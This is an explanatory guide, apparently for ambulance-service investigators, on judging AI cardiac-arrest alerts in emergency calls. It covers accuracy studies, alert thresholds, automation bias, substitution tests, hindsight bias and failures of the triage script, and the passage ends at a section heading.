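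The software detected 772 of the 918 arrests, a sensitivity of 84.1%. Its specificity, the share of other calls for which it gave no alert, was 97.3%. Its positive predictive value, the share of its alerts that were right, was only 20.9%. Call handlers recognised 72.5% of the arrests, with a specificity of 98.8% and a positive predictive value of 33.0%. The software was also faster, with a median of 44 seconds against 54 for the call handlers.

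Investigators should be careful about judging live calls by these figures. The researchers scored the software on its result at the end of each recording, so an arrest it detected too late to help could still count as a success. They left out 724 calls that were damaged or cut off within ten seconds, so the sensitivity doesn't reflect the audio capture failures an investigator may be looking for. The speed comparison may also be biased towards the software. The clock for call handlers stopped only when they or the caller mentioned an arrest, CPR or a defibrillator aloud, though a call handler may suspect an arrest some time before saying so.

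In the Copenhagen study, the software missed 146 cardiac arrests. Call handlers had recognised only 10 of these, presumably because they and the software had to work from the same misleading words. So when the software gives no alert for a real arrest, the call handler is unlikely to have noticed it either.

In Sweden, the model and the call handlers overlapped less in the arrests they detected than in Copenhagen. Byrsell, Claesson and Ringh (2021), in *Machine learning can support dispatchers*, tested a model on calls from 2018, comprising 851 arrests and 85,205 other calls according to ILCOR's summary. The model detected 86% of the arrests and call handlers detected 84%, including 38 of the 122 that the model missed. The study has no single specificity or predictive value to compare with Copenhagen's, because the researchers could set the model to different false-positive rates and reported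 results for several.

A specification can be too weak if it sets a detection rate without a time limit. In the Swedish figures, the model detected 86% of arrests at some point in the call but only 36% within the first minute, compared with 25% for call handlers. A supplier could truthfully advertise the 86% figure, but the 36% figure would be more useful to a trust that needed early warnings.

The Copenhagen model performed about as well in live use as it had on old recordings. Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues found a sensitivity of 84.5% and a specificity of 97.1% across 169,236 calls. A randomised trial in Copenhagen, *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Collatz Christensen and colleagues, 2021), found similar accuracy, but apparently from largely the same calls, so it is not independent confirmation.

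### Where performance stands in late 2026

Newer research has added little on this point. Lee and colleagues searched for studies published between January 2021 and August 2026 and found only three on detecting cardiac arrest during emergency calls: the Swedish one, the Copenhagen study of live errors and the randomised trial. *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, a systematic review published in July 2026, also includes just three studies on recognising arrests and activating the emergency response. The best figures therefore describe software tested on calls from 2018 and 2019. Speech recognition and language models have improved greatly since then, so a current product may well do better, but nobody seems to have published evidence that one does.

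Recent work has mostly moved to other tasks. A 2025 study by Ferri and colleagues, which the review covers, used the answers and free text that call handlers recorded to predict whether an emergency was life-threatening. The predictions had an F1 score, a measure that combines sensitivity and predictive value, 18 percentage points higher than existing practice. In another study, answers from GPT-4o Mini, a small language model, agreed with those of paramedics 76.5% of the time in scenarios about dispatch priorities.

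Many of these figures come from limited testing. Eleven of the 18 studies developed a model and tested it only on data from the same source. One study reported 95% accuracy on 20 cases, which means 19 correct answers and is compatible with a true accuracy of 75%.

None of the eleven checked calibration either, that is, whether about 74% of the cases a model scores at 0.74 turn out to be real. Without such a check, an investigator shouldn't tell the widow that the software estimated a 74% chance that her husband was in cardiac arrest. If the tool were like Copenhagen's, only about a fifth of the calls above the threshold would be arrests, and the share would be lower still among calls just below it.

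### The errors to expect in 100,000 calls

The Copenhagen control room handles a little over 100,000 calls a year. At the rates in the 2019 results, about 845 of every 100,000 calls would concern a cardiac arrest. With a sensitivity of 84.1%, the software would detect 711 of them and miss 134. It would also wrongly flag 2.7% of the other 99,155 calls, or 2,677. Of the 3,388 alerts in total, 711 (21%) would be correct.

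On an average day the control room would see about nine alerts, two of them correct, and the system would miss a case every two or three days. Most alerts would be false despite a specificity of 97.3%, because for every arrest there are 117 other calls that could set off a false alert.

Most of the correct alerts would be for arrests that the call handler recognised anyway, though perhaps a little later. In the 2019 study, the software detected 117 arrests that call handlers had missed altogether, or roughly one for every 31 alerts.

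The predictive value can change even if the software has not. In live use in Copenhagen it fell to 17.1%, according to Lee and colleagues, although sensitivity and specificity barely changed. It fell mainly because cardiac arrests made up a smaller share of calls, about 0.7% instead of 0.8%. A trust that sees more false alerts per real arrest should check what share of its calls were arrests before blaming a software update.

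A malfunction that caused 15 extra misses a year would be easy to overlook among the 134 expected, so investigators have reason to keep testing even though some misses are expected.

### What a different threshold would have done

A threshold of 0.70 would have produced an alert for the husband. Before concluding that 0.80 was too high, investigators need to know what else the lower threshold would have changed. The table gives rough estimates for the same 100,000 calls. Only the row marked "as in the 2019 study" uses published accuracy. The other rows make the simplifying assumption that the scores of arrests and of other calls each form a bell curve of the same width. A trust should use its own data instead.

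| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed cases | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 75% | 98.8% | 211 | 1,190 | 35% |
| As in the 2019 study | 84.1% | 97.3% | 134 | 2,677 | 21% |
| Lower | 90% | 95% | 84 | 4,958 | 13% |
| Lowest | 95% | 90% | 42 | 9,916 | 7% |

Raising the software's sensitivity from the study's setting to 90% would detect 50 more arrests, with about 46 extra false alerts for each. Raising it from 90% to 95% would detect another 42, with about 118 extra false alerts for each. False alerts take up call handlers' time and may lead them to close the alert box without reading it. The control room's actual sensitivity could then fall even as the software's rises.

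Whoever set the threshold at 0.80 accepted some trade-off of this kind, knowingly or not. The fair test is whether that choice was reasonable given what the service knew then. Investigators can't judge that from one patient's score, because with almost any threshold, some arrest will score just below it.

### Telling a real fall from bad luck

If the software was updated before the husband's call, investigators will want to compare its performance before and after the update. This is hard because cardiac arrests are rare. If a service has 20 a month and its tool has 84% sensitivity, the tool can be expected to miss about three a month. Even when nothing is wrong, it will miss five or more in roughly one month in five.

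Suppose the alert's sensitivity fell from 84% to 74% after the update. Statistical tests are usually designed to have a 5% risk of finding a change when there was none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. To meet that standard, a service that already knows its normal sensitivity precisely needs about 120 real arrests after the update. A service that has to estimate sensitivity both before and after the update needs about 260 real arrests from each period.

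Copenhagen, with 918 arrests a year, would accumulate 120 cases in about seven weeks and 260 in about 15. The service with 20 arrests a month would need six months and 13 months. After 120 arrests, the fault would already have caused about 12 extra missed cases. Small services using the same version would benefit from pooling their results. A service that tests its figures every month should decide in advance what result will raise an alarm, because repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely.

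Counting alerts gives a quicker warning, because investigators don't have to find out what happened to the patients. The Copenhagen model flagged 3.4% of live calls. At that rate, a service with 100,000 calls a year would normally see between 250 and 320 alerts a month, and a sudden drop to 200 would be obvious. Since most alerts are false, a drop doesn't prove that the software is missing more arrests, but it is a good reason to check.

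The most efficient check is to replay recordings of a fixed set of past arrests through both versions. Suppose the old version detects 420 of 500 arrests and the new one detects 395, a fall of five percentage points. The new version misses 35 arrests that the old one detected and detects 10 that the old one missed. A split that uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. To find the same fall from live calls, a service would need around 950 arrests in each period. The supplier must not have trained either version on these recordings, or the result will look better than it should. Replaying also can't reveal an update that broke the audio link or the display, so a service still has to count what happens on live calls.

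### What explanation methods add

Some methods try to show why a model gave a particular score. One of the best known, LIME, makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by removing different words from a transcript, and records how the score changes. It then fits a simple model to those changes and highlights the words that seemed to matter most. Amann and colleagues, two of whom helped start the Copenhagen project, suggest that such highlights might help call handlers judge an alert. The Copenhagen software gave no explanations, which they think may be one reason call handlers didn't trust it.

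The highlights can help an investigator decide where to look. If the method shows that "he's snoring" lowered the husband's score, the model may have learned to associate snoring with sleep, and the investigator can test other calls that mention snoring. If it highlights a street name, the model may have picked up an accidental pattern in its training data.

But the highlights come from a simpler model that only approximates the real one, and Amann and colleagues warn that the approximation may be wrong for some inputs. The simpler model may not use the same features as the real one. The highlights also show association, not cause, and a plausible explanation can stop people from looking further. Amann and colleagues cite experiments in which people who could see how a model worked became worse at spotting its mistakes, possibly because they had too much information to take in. A supplier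 could also choose an accurate explanation that leaves out embarrassing details.

When the alert missed a case, an explanation of the classifier can also mislead, because it can only highlight words that reached the classifier. If the caller said "snoring" but the recogniser wrote "storing", the explanation might show no sign of abnormal breathing even though the caller described it. The investigator should therefore correct the transcript before asking for an explanation.

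It is usually better to change the input and run the real model again. If replacing "snoring" with "gasping" raises the score from 0.74 to 0.88, the investigator has observed the model's behaviour directly rather than through an approximation. Amann and colleagues point out that finding useful changes of this kind can be difficult and require a lot of computation, and an edited sentence may be one that no caller would say. The result also applies to only one call, so the investigator should try the same swap in other calls before describing it in the report as a weakness of the model.

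## How can they tell whether the call handler made an error?

Suppose the alert did work in the call about the snoring husband, who was in cardiac arrest. It appeared at 1 minute 10 seconds, and the call handler closed it four seconds later and moved on to the husband's medical history. Before deciding whether this was the error it appears to be, investigators need to know what call handlers normally do with such an alert. The best evidence comes from the randomised trial in Copenhagen.

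### The Copenhagen trial

From September 2018 to December 2019, Blomberg and colleagues ran the software on live emergency calls. The model flagged a suspected cardiac arrest on 5,242 calls, and a random number generator determined whether the call handler would see the alert. In about half of these calls, a conspicuous alert appeared on the call handler's main screen, while in the rest the system only recorded when the alert would have appeared. The call handlers, who were nurses and paramedics, could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it they had to send an ambulance and a doctor-staffed vehicle at once.

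Most of the alerts were false. The researchers excluded those calls and some others, such as calls where someone had already started CPR, which left 654 confirmed arrests.

| Outcome | Alert shown (318 arrests) | Alert hidden (336 arrests) |
|---|---|---|
| Call handler recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Time from alert to recognition | 20 seconds | 22 seconds |
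| Call handler started CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Average time to CPR instructions | 2.52 minutes | 2.48 minutes |

The alert made no statistically significant difference to whether call handlers recognised a cardiac arrest or gave CPR instructions, or to how quickly they did either. The third row matters most to an investigator. Call handlers who saw the alert recognised the arrest 20 seconds after it appeared, and those who saw no alert recognised it 22 seconds after one would have appeared. So if a log shows that a call handler acted just after an alert, they may have been about to act anyway.

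With this many arrests, the 2.6-point difference in recognition is compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of about seven points, so the trial doesn't prove that alerts are useless.

There was also little room for improvement. The trial counted only arrests that the model had detected, and call handlers recognised 90.5% of those without help, compared with 72.5% of all arrests in the 2019 study. That left 9.5 points to gain, less than the ten-point difference the researchers had planned the trial to detect.

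Blomberg and colleagues suggest that false alerts put call handlers off, and say they should have trained staff more. Another possible reason is that the alert came without an explanation or, as Amann and colleagues note, a level of confidence. The same staff also took calls with and without alerts, so they may have learned from the alerts to recognise arrests without them. These explanations are all plausible, but the trial didn't test them, which would have required varying the number of false alerts, the training or the display.

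False alerts can affect call handlers through alert fatigue or distrust. Alert fatigue means that people stop responding properly because they see so many alerts. That seems unlikely in Copenhagen, where the screens showed 2,581 alerts in 16 months, or about five a day for the whole control room. However, 82% of the alerts in the group that saw them were false, and a call handler whose last four alerts were wrong has a reason to distrust the next one.

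In the figures Amann and colleagues published, the call handler saw an alert and still didn't recognise the arrest in 22 of the 318 arrests. In the other 296, nobody can tell whether the alert helped. These figures don't support their statement that call handlers rarely acted adequately on the alerts. But the 22 cases are a useful benchmark, because they show that clinically trained staff missed about 7% of arrests with an alert on the screen.

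### Trials since then

Lee and colleagues found only one other randomised trial of AI in emergency call-taking or dispatch up to August 2026, and its result was more encouraging. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) studied two Swedish dispatch centres when several low-priority patients were waiting for one ambulance. Staff pressed a button to compare the patients, and in a randomly chosen half of the 1,245 situations the tool marked the one at highest risk.

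With the tool, the ambulance went first to the patient with the worst vital signs in 68.3% of situations, compared with 62.5% without it. Choosing at random would have achieved 55.7%. Spangler and colleagues warn that the result can lose statistical significance if they change only the random numbers used to fill in missing data, and Lee and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias.

However, the tool clearly influenced staff. They chose the patient it marked in 80.9% of situations, compared with 54.0% when they couldn't see its choice. This may be partly because they had asked for the advice just as they were about to decide, whereas the Copenhagen alert arrived during a conversation. Nobody seems to have tested that explanation.

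No published trial has yet tested showing call handlers alerts for stroke. The review *Methods for improving the identification of acute stroke during ambulance calls* reports that a Danish model tested on past calls found 63.0% of strokes, compared with 52.7% for call handlers. In Norway, Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues (2026) report in *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* that their model detected 81.0% of strokes in past calls, including 9 of 14 that the control room had missed. The Copenhagen trial is a reason not to assume that call handlers would have recognised those nine if they had seen an alert.

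### Following wrong advice and dismissing right advice

A call handler can follow an alert that is wrong or dismiss one that is right. The first is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, without enough checking. Researchers usually measure it by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the experiment with the largest effect, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

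A 2025 trial in Pakistan tested whether training protects people from AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases after completing a 20-hour course on using AI critically. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in ChatGPT's answers to three of the six cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. The scores cover all six cases, so the effect on the three with errors was presumably larger.

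Wrong AI feedback has a smaller effect in some studies. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people reading X-rays gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Wrong feedback then lowered their accuracy by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4 points. Answering first may have limited the effect of wrong feedback.

How much people rely on AI advice also seems to depend on the kind of person and task. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a group of mostly nurses accepted half of the wrong recommendations, although they trusted these less than the correct ones. The same article cites a study of 223 dermatologists who relied little on AI advice of any kind.

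There is less research on people dismissing correct advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* found that doctors looking for early cancer in the gullet disregarded correct AI suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first answer even though the AI agreed with it.

### When a person and a machine make the same mistake

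A call handler who makes the same mistake as the software hasn't necessarily been influenced by it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 spoken consultations between 13 Spanish family doctors and simulated patients, which are more like emergency calls than scan reading is. An AI system listened to the consultations and displayed possible diagnoses in some of them. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of the consultations where they could see the suggestion and in 38.8% of those where it was hidden.

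The difference was not statistically significant, and one of the researchers works for the company that makes the system. An older experiment gives stronger evidence in the same direction. In 2003, Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti asked 30 trainee doctors to read ECGs (heart traces), some with a wrong computer interpretation. The trainees agreed with the wrong interpretation about 68% of the time when they saw it and about 35% when they didn't.

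In both experiments, then, more than half of the apparent agreement with the machine might have happened without it. The same is probably true when the software and the call handler both miss an arrest, because, as noted earlier, the caller's words can mislead both. To attribute the call handler's mistake to automation bias, investigators need further evidence, such as the call handler saying that the empty screen reassured them, or a test in which colleagues do better with the software switched off.

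### What silence teaches a call handler

These experiments use tools that are usually right. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment on decisions in medical emergencies, used a simulated AI that was correct 75% of the time. This rate was meant to produce enough errors to reveal over-reliance without making participants distrust the AI.

A cardiac arrest alert, by contrast, is right only about one time in five, as the earlier calculation of errors in 100,000 calls showed. In more than 99.8% of calls without an alert, the patient is not in cardiac arrest, mainly because arrests are rare. Someone who learns from experience will therefore come to doubt the alerts but trust the software when it gives none.

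That trust is misplaced when the call handler already suspects a cardiac arrest. Suppose a call handler thinks there is a 50% chance that the husband is in cardiac arrest, and no alert appears by the end of the call. With the accuracy found in the 2019 study, the chance should fall to about 14%, which is still far too high to stop asking about his breathing. The true figure may be higher for a call as misleading as this one. Early in a call, the lack of an alert is even weaker evidence, since the model may not yet have processed enough of the conversation.

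In the Copenhagen trial, silence could also mean that the software wasn't working. The servers were too small, so it analysed only 75% of calls, and staff couldn't tell when it was off. None of the experiments above measured how call handlers respond to silence, though silence could do the most harm in a missed case.

### Can a human check be the safeguard?

Regulators and suppliers often rely on a person to catch an AI tool's mistakes. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, BMJ, May 2026) argues that this can't be a failsafe and that it shifts responsibility for safety from developers to clinicians. In its example, a doctor thinks a thyroid lump is harmless, but an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the flag could lead to needless treatment, while rejecting it takes extra time and paperwork and leaves the doctor open to blame if the tool was right. Clinicians are already short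 of time and attention, and they can't see how the software reached its answer.

A call handler has even less time, and if they dismiss a correct alert, the log will contain a time-stamped record of it. The experiments with planted errors and the Swedish dispatch trial both support the argument that people are unreliable checkers. In the trial, staff overruled the tool in about a fifth of situations, and Spangler and colleagues later calculated that always following it would have raised the share of correct choices from 68.3% to 72.2%. A coloured marker showed the model's confidence, but staff followed high-confidence advice hardly more often than the rest.

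Lee and colleagues argue that call handlers should make the final decision and be able to override the AI, with a record of what it advised and what they decided. If staff in Copenhagen had obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests but sent 1,519 more full emergency responses, or about 28 for each extra arrest. A person who can talk to the caller can rule out many false alerts in seconds. A person also has to answer for each patient's care, because software can't.

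Both arguments are sound, but they don't apply equally to every failure. It's reasonable to expect the call handler to ask about the patient's breathing again when an alert appears. Without an alert, nothing prompts them to check, and they can't be expected to spot a mistake in software whose workings they can't see. They are still responsible for following the protocol and listening to the caller, as they would be without the software. But a service that relies on the call handler to notice missed cases has no real protection against them.

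### Judging the decision as it looked at the time

Investigators can't blame anyone in a PSIRF learning response, but they still have to describe and explain what the call handler did. They can fairly call it an error only if a competent colleague with the same information and training would probably have acted differently.

Investigators should start with a timeline of what the call handler could hear and see, second by second. At 1 minute 14 seconds, the call handler had heard that the husband had collapsed and was snoring, and had seen an alert. The call handler didn't know the model's score or what the ambulance crew would find. Investigators should leave those facts out of the timeline until they have judged the call handler's decision.

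Investigators should next establish whether the call handler could reasonably have noticed and understood the alert. The display test described earlier shows whether the alert was visible, but the call handler may have been busy with other tasks. In *If you miss that first step in the chain of survival* (Perera, Birnie and colleagues, 2023), ten ambulance call handlers in Western Australia described listening for background sounds, checking maps and arranging help while trying to control the scene. One of them said, "You're doing 87 things at once." An alert that looks obvious in a screenshot may not have been obvious during the call, so investigators should also list what else the call handler was doing in those four seconds.

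The local rule matters too, and it may be less clear than managers think. Even published accounts of the Copenhagen rule differ. Blomberg and colleagues say that staff could ignore an alert, while Amann and colleagues say that the protocol required staff to ask again whether the patient was conscious and breathing before disregarding one. Closing the alert after four seconds was permitted under the first version but broke the protocol under the second. Investigators should find the wording that was in force on the day and ask several call handlers what they understood it to mean.

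A training record shows only that someone attended. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still followed wrong advice, so investigators should look at what the course taught. They should check whether it explained what to do when the caller says the patient is breathing but the alert suggests otherwise, and whether staff practised with a real arrest for which no alert appeared. If the course gave only the tool's headline accuracy, it may have encouraged the harmful assumption that no alert meant no arrest.

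### Asking colleagues to take the same call

The most direct way to find out what a competent colleague would have done is to give colleagues the same call. Safety specialists call this a substitution test. A proper test takes more work than the informal version investigators often use, in which they describe the case to a few experienced people who already know that it went badly.

An actor should play the wife, because participants may ask questions that the original call handler didn't, and a recording can't answer them. The actor uses the wife's words and imitates the husband's breathing if a participant asks to hear it. The alert looks the same as it did in the original call and appears at the same point in the conversation. Participants should have similar training and experience to the original call handler, and should know nothing about the incident. They take the call in real time,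 among perhaps a dozen others, some with false alerts and some with no alert. The person scoring their responses shouldn't know what the original call handler did.

Having more participants gives a more precise estimate of how many colleagues would do the same. If all five participants close the alert and carry on, the true share who would do so could still be as low as about half. If all ten do, it is probably at least 69%. Twenty participants would be better, though many trusts would have to borrow some from another ambulance service that uses the same protocol.

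| Of 20 colleagues, how many closed the alert and carried on | Likely share among all similar staff | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 56–94% | The response was normal, so the explanation probably lies in the alert, the script or the training |
| 10 | 27–73% | The call was ambiguous, and a finding of error would be hard to defend |
| 2 | 1–32% | The response was unusual, and investigators should ask what was different for this person on this shift |

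An unusual response may have a good explanation, such as the call handler being in the eleventh hour of a shift or having seen three false alerts that morning. A common response can still be a poor one, because a whole control room can fall into the habit of closing alerts unread. If investigators find that most colleagues would have done the same, they should look for the cause of the habit.

People who know they are being tested listen more carefully and expect something to go wrong, so the test probably underestimates how many would have missed the arrest on an ordinary shift. If most participants still miss it, that is strong evidence that the call handler wasn't unusually careless, but a result where most recognise it is weaker evidence against the call handler than it seems.

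The same method can show whether the software influenced the decision. In a missed case, half the participants could take the call with the software on but silent, and the other half could be told it is off. But small groups will reveal only large effects. If 9 of 20 people ask about breathing again with the software on and 15 of 20 with it off, a difference that big would arise by chance about one time in ten.

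### Hindsight and the record of a closed alert

People who know how a case ended tend to think the ending was easier to foresee than it was (hindsight bias). They also tend to judge a decision by its result, so the same act seems worse if the patient dies (outcome bias).

In 1991, Caplan, Posner and Cheney showed how strongly this affects expert reviewers. They gave 112 anaesthetists descriptions of real cases in which a patient was harmed. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points.

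AI alerts could make the problem worse, because the log records a clear sequence of events but not the call handler's doubt at the time. It shows that the alert appeared at 1:10, that the call handler closed it at 1:14, and that the patient was in cardiac arrest. A reviewer sees this one correct alert but not the many others the call handler had seen, most of which were wrong.

One remedy is to have someone judge the call before learning the outcome. The reviewer should receive several calls, including some with good outcomes, because a reviewer who receives only one will guess that it ended badly. Another remedy is to look at alerts that colleagues closed on calls where the patient turned out to be fine. If the trust checks 30 such calls and finds that staff closed most of the alerts within a few seconds without asking another question, the husband's call handler was following a common practice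 that the trust had accepted for as long as nobody came to harm.

Investigators can fairly report that the false alerts may explain a quick dismissal and that it was still not good practice. With a one-in-five chance of cardiac arrest, another question about breathing is well worth the few seconds it takes.

### Interviewing and supporting the call handler

In the interview, the call handler should first describe the call from memory, then listen to the recording, and only then see the software's log. The interviewer can get an account of the call by asking questions such as "What did you think was happening at that point?" An interviewer who asks "Why did you ignore the alert?" is assuming that the call handler saw it, understood it and chose to reject it.

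The interviewer should also ask about ordinary shifts, including how often alerts appear, how often they are right, what colleagues do with them and what people usually take an empty screen to mean. The answers may be more reliable than the call handler's explanation of one four-second decision, which may be a sincere reconstruction. If the call handler says "I assumed the software would have picked it up", that may be a true memory or a guess, and investigators should compare it with the recording and the clicks.

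The call handler's confidence is poor evidence of whether they checked the alert. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians using an AI tool got 62.5% of diagnoses right when the tool's suggestion was correct and 40.0% when it was wrong, but their confidence didn't track the tool's accuracy.

The call handler may also be badly shaken. The call handlers Perera and colleagues interviewed felt a strong personal stake in cardiac arrest calls, and one recalled wondering after a difficult call whether she could have said more. They also spoke of the need for follow-up, time away from the phones and a chance to talk. An alert in the log can add to the distress because it seems to prove that the answer was on the screen.

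A manager should tell the call handler about the alert privately, before a colleague or lawyer does, and explain how often such alerts are wrong. The call handler should have a named contact outside the investigation and a say in when they return to calls. They should be able to bring a colleague or union representative to the interview. They should also see the draft findings and be able to correct them. If there may be an inquest, they need independent advice early.

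Taking a call handler off calls can look like a punishment even when a manager means it kindly, but sending them straight back is also risky because they may face another alert within days. Working a few shifts beside an experienced colleague, with the alerts on and time to discuss each one, would help them regain confidence and let the trust see up close how people use the tool in practice.

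## When does the cause lie in the protocol or in how the tool was introduced?

A call handler can ask every scripted question in the right order and still leave a patient in cardiac arrest without CPR. If a substitution test shows that most colleagues would have handled the husband's call the same way, investigators should examine the triage protocol and how managers introduced the software, because those colleagues share both.

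### How a script can fail when everyone follows it

Suppose the script asks only whether the patient is breathing, and the call handler has to record yes or no. The patient's wife says he is snoring, the call handler records "yes", and the next question is about his medical history. Nobody has broken a rule, but neither answer fits agonal breathing, the gasping that occurs in cardiac arrest.

Something similar happened to Caragh Melling, who was 37 when she collapsed at home in December 2014. Nobody recognised her agonal breathing during the 999 call, so nobody told her partner to start CPR. The coroner heard that the ambulance service's previous triage system had included a tool for checking a patient's breathing (Brittain, 2016, *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths*). The call handler recorded each breath, and the tool gave a warning if the breathing was inadequate. NHS Pathways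 had no such tool. Someone had raised the gap with its managers in 2014, apparently without result. By the time of the inquest, the ambulance service had added its own question about whether the breathing was noisy. If the caller said yes, staff presumed agonal breathing and sent the fastest response.

With that question, the service would have caught the case of the snoring husband. It would also have sent crews at top speed to some people who were only snoring after a seizure or heavy drinking, which it evidently considered acceptable. Brittain concluded that Melling died of natural causes, so the case doesn't establish that earlier CPR would have saved her. The case is also ten years old, so investigators need the exact wording in use on the day of the call they are investigating.

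The order of the questions can also do harm. Suppose the alert appears 1 minute 10 seconds into the call and the call handler accepts it at 1:14, but the CPR instructions don't open until the caller has answered five more questions. Investigators can use the recording to work out the earliest a flawless call handler could have started the instructions. If that was 2:04 and this call handler started them at 2:10, the script accounts for 50 of the 56 seconds after the alert was accepted, and the call handler for six. Without this calculation, a reviewer will see only that a minute passed between the alert and the instructions.

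A service can also introduce alerts without deciding what staff should do when an alert conflicts with the script. Call handlers then have to make up their own rules when, for example, they have recorded that the caller's husband is breathing but the screen shows a suspected cardiac arrest. NHS Pathways staff do have a general rule for complex calls, which is to get help from a clinician. NHS England's *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2026), a letter to a coroner, gives the training motto as "If in doubt, shout." That suits a call about an unfamiliar medicine, but during a cardiac arrest the patient gets no compressions while the call handler waits for a clinician. A better rule would be to ask about the breathing again at once, and to start CPR instructions if the caller can't quickly confirm that it is normal. If the service had no rule, investigators should state this in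 their report before discussing what the call handler did.

### What coroners and national investigators have found

The following cases are useful because the investigators had to separate the wording of a script from the conduct of the person reading it out. None of the cases involved an AI alert, and the concerns were about the content of the scripts, not a malfunction in the software that displays them.

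Roman Barr was 22 when he died of an asthma attack in December 2023. The ambulance service took three calls about him, put him in Category 2 and twice warned his family that no ambulance would be free for several hours. His family drove him to hospital, and he went into cardiac arrest on the way. His lips were bluish during the first call, but the call handler never learned this. The NHS Pathways question was whether the patient was "a deathly colour". Roman's father didn't understand the question, and he told the call handler that Roman was of mixed ethnicity with a darker skin tone. The call handler didn't ask whether Roman's lips were blue or grey.

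In *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths*, the coroner Linda Lee (2026) found that clearer wording of the script's question would probably have put Roman in Category 1, with an ambulance in about ten minutes, and that earlier treatment by a crew would probably have prevented his death. Those responsible for the script had already turned down a proposal to change the question. Lee also found that delays in handing patients over at hospitals had left no crews free.

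NHS England defended the question in a reply, *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (NHS England, 2026). The question is meant to detect shock, and call handlers can see supporting information that helps them rephrase it. NHS England revised the question's content in November 2020 to account for darker skin and added a training unit on the subject in September 2021. In June 2025, after feedback from West Midlands Ambulance Service about Roman's death, it also lowered the threshold for sending a Category 1 ambulance to people with asthma, so that either an altered mental state or the appearance of shock is now enough.

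The lower threshold should help, but somebody still has to find out that the lips are blue. NHS England is relying on call handlers to rephrase the question for a confused caller, but the guidance and training for this were already in place when Roman's father rang. One call can't show how often the question confuses callers. NHS England could estimate this by listening to a sample of recordings and counting the callers who ask what the question means.

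NHS England also declined a change after the death of Muluembet Yohanes in February 2025. Yohanes had recently had brain surgery, and London Ambulance Service wanted the guidance for the head injury and vomiting scripts to mention neurosurgery. NHS England replied that the scripts follow symptoms and can't include a question for every operation. The objection is reasonable because extra questions delay other callers. NHS Pathways supports more than 2.5 million assessments a month, and five more seconds per assessment would add about 3,500 hours a month. NHS England decided instead to review how it trains staff to use a separate route for patients who have a hospital plan. The coroner understood by mid-June 2026 that the ambulance service had already raised the case, but the NHS Pathways team says it formally received the report on 30 July. A trust that finds a fault in a national script should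 therefore get written confirmation that its report has arrived.

An investigation can fault both the script and the call handler. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Drew Greaves-Pimblett*, a coroner's report from 2026, records that the North West Ambulance Service found that a call it had handled fell below the appropriate standard. The coroner also saw a gap in the national script, which gave call handlers too little help with probing questions about basics such as breathing.

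Sometimes the script lacks a necessary question. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Kenneth Cully Prevention of future deaths report* (2026) concerns NHS Pathways' failure to establish whether a bleed was under control. National investigators reported that the NHS 111 algorithm for Covid-19 calls left no room to assess a caller's other illnesses (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2024).

England's ambulance services use two scripts, so investigators can put one caller's answers through both. HSIB, the predecessor of HSSIB, examined both systems' instructions for emergencies in pregnancy. In *Maternity pre-arrival instructions by 999 call handlers*, HSIB reports that similar concerns had come up in 15 of its maternity investigations. In the main case, according to Mondaq's *999 call handlers maternity instructions report*, staff were using the Medical Priority Dispatch System, which was not sensitive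 to the possibility that the placenta had come away from the womb too early. The call handler told the mother to gather string during a haemorrhage, which was inconsistent with NHS Pathways. HSIB recommended formal oversight of such instructions, and the Department of Health and Social Care accepted the recommendation. When two scripts differ, investigators can conclude that the call handler's instruction was a choice made by whoever wrote the script, though they can't tell from the difference alone which script is right.

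A change to the script can also affect the AI tool. The model was trained on calls that followed an older script, and NHS Pathways has a new release about every 12 weeks. If a release rewords the breathing question, callers will answer in different words, and the model may miss signs it used to detect. Replaying old recordings won't reveal this, so a trust needs to test the model on calls made since the release, or on acted calls that use the new script.

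### The decisions managers made before launch

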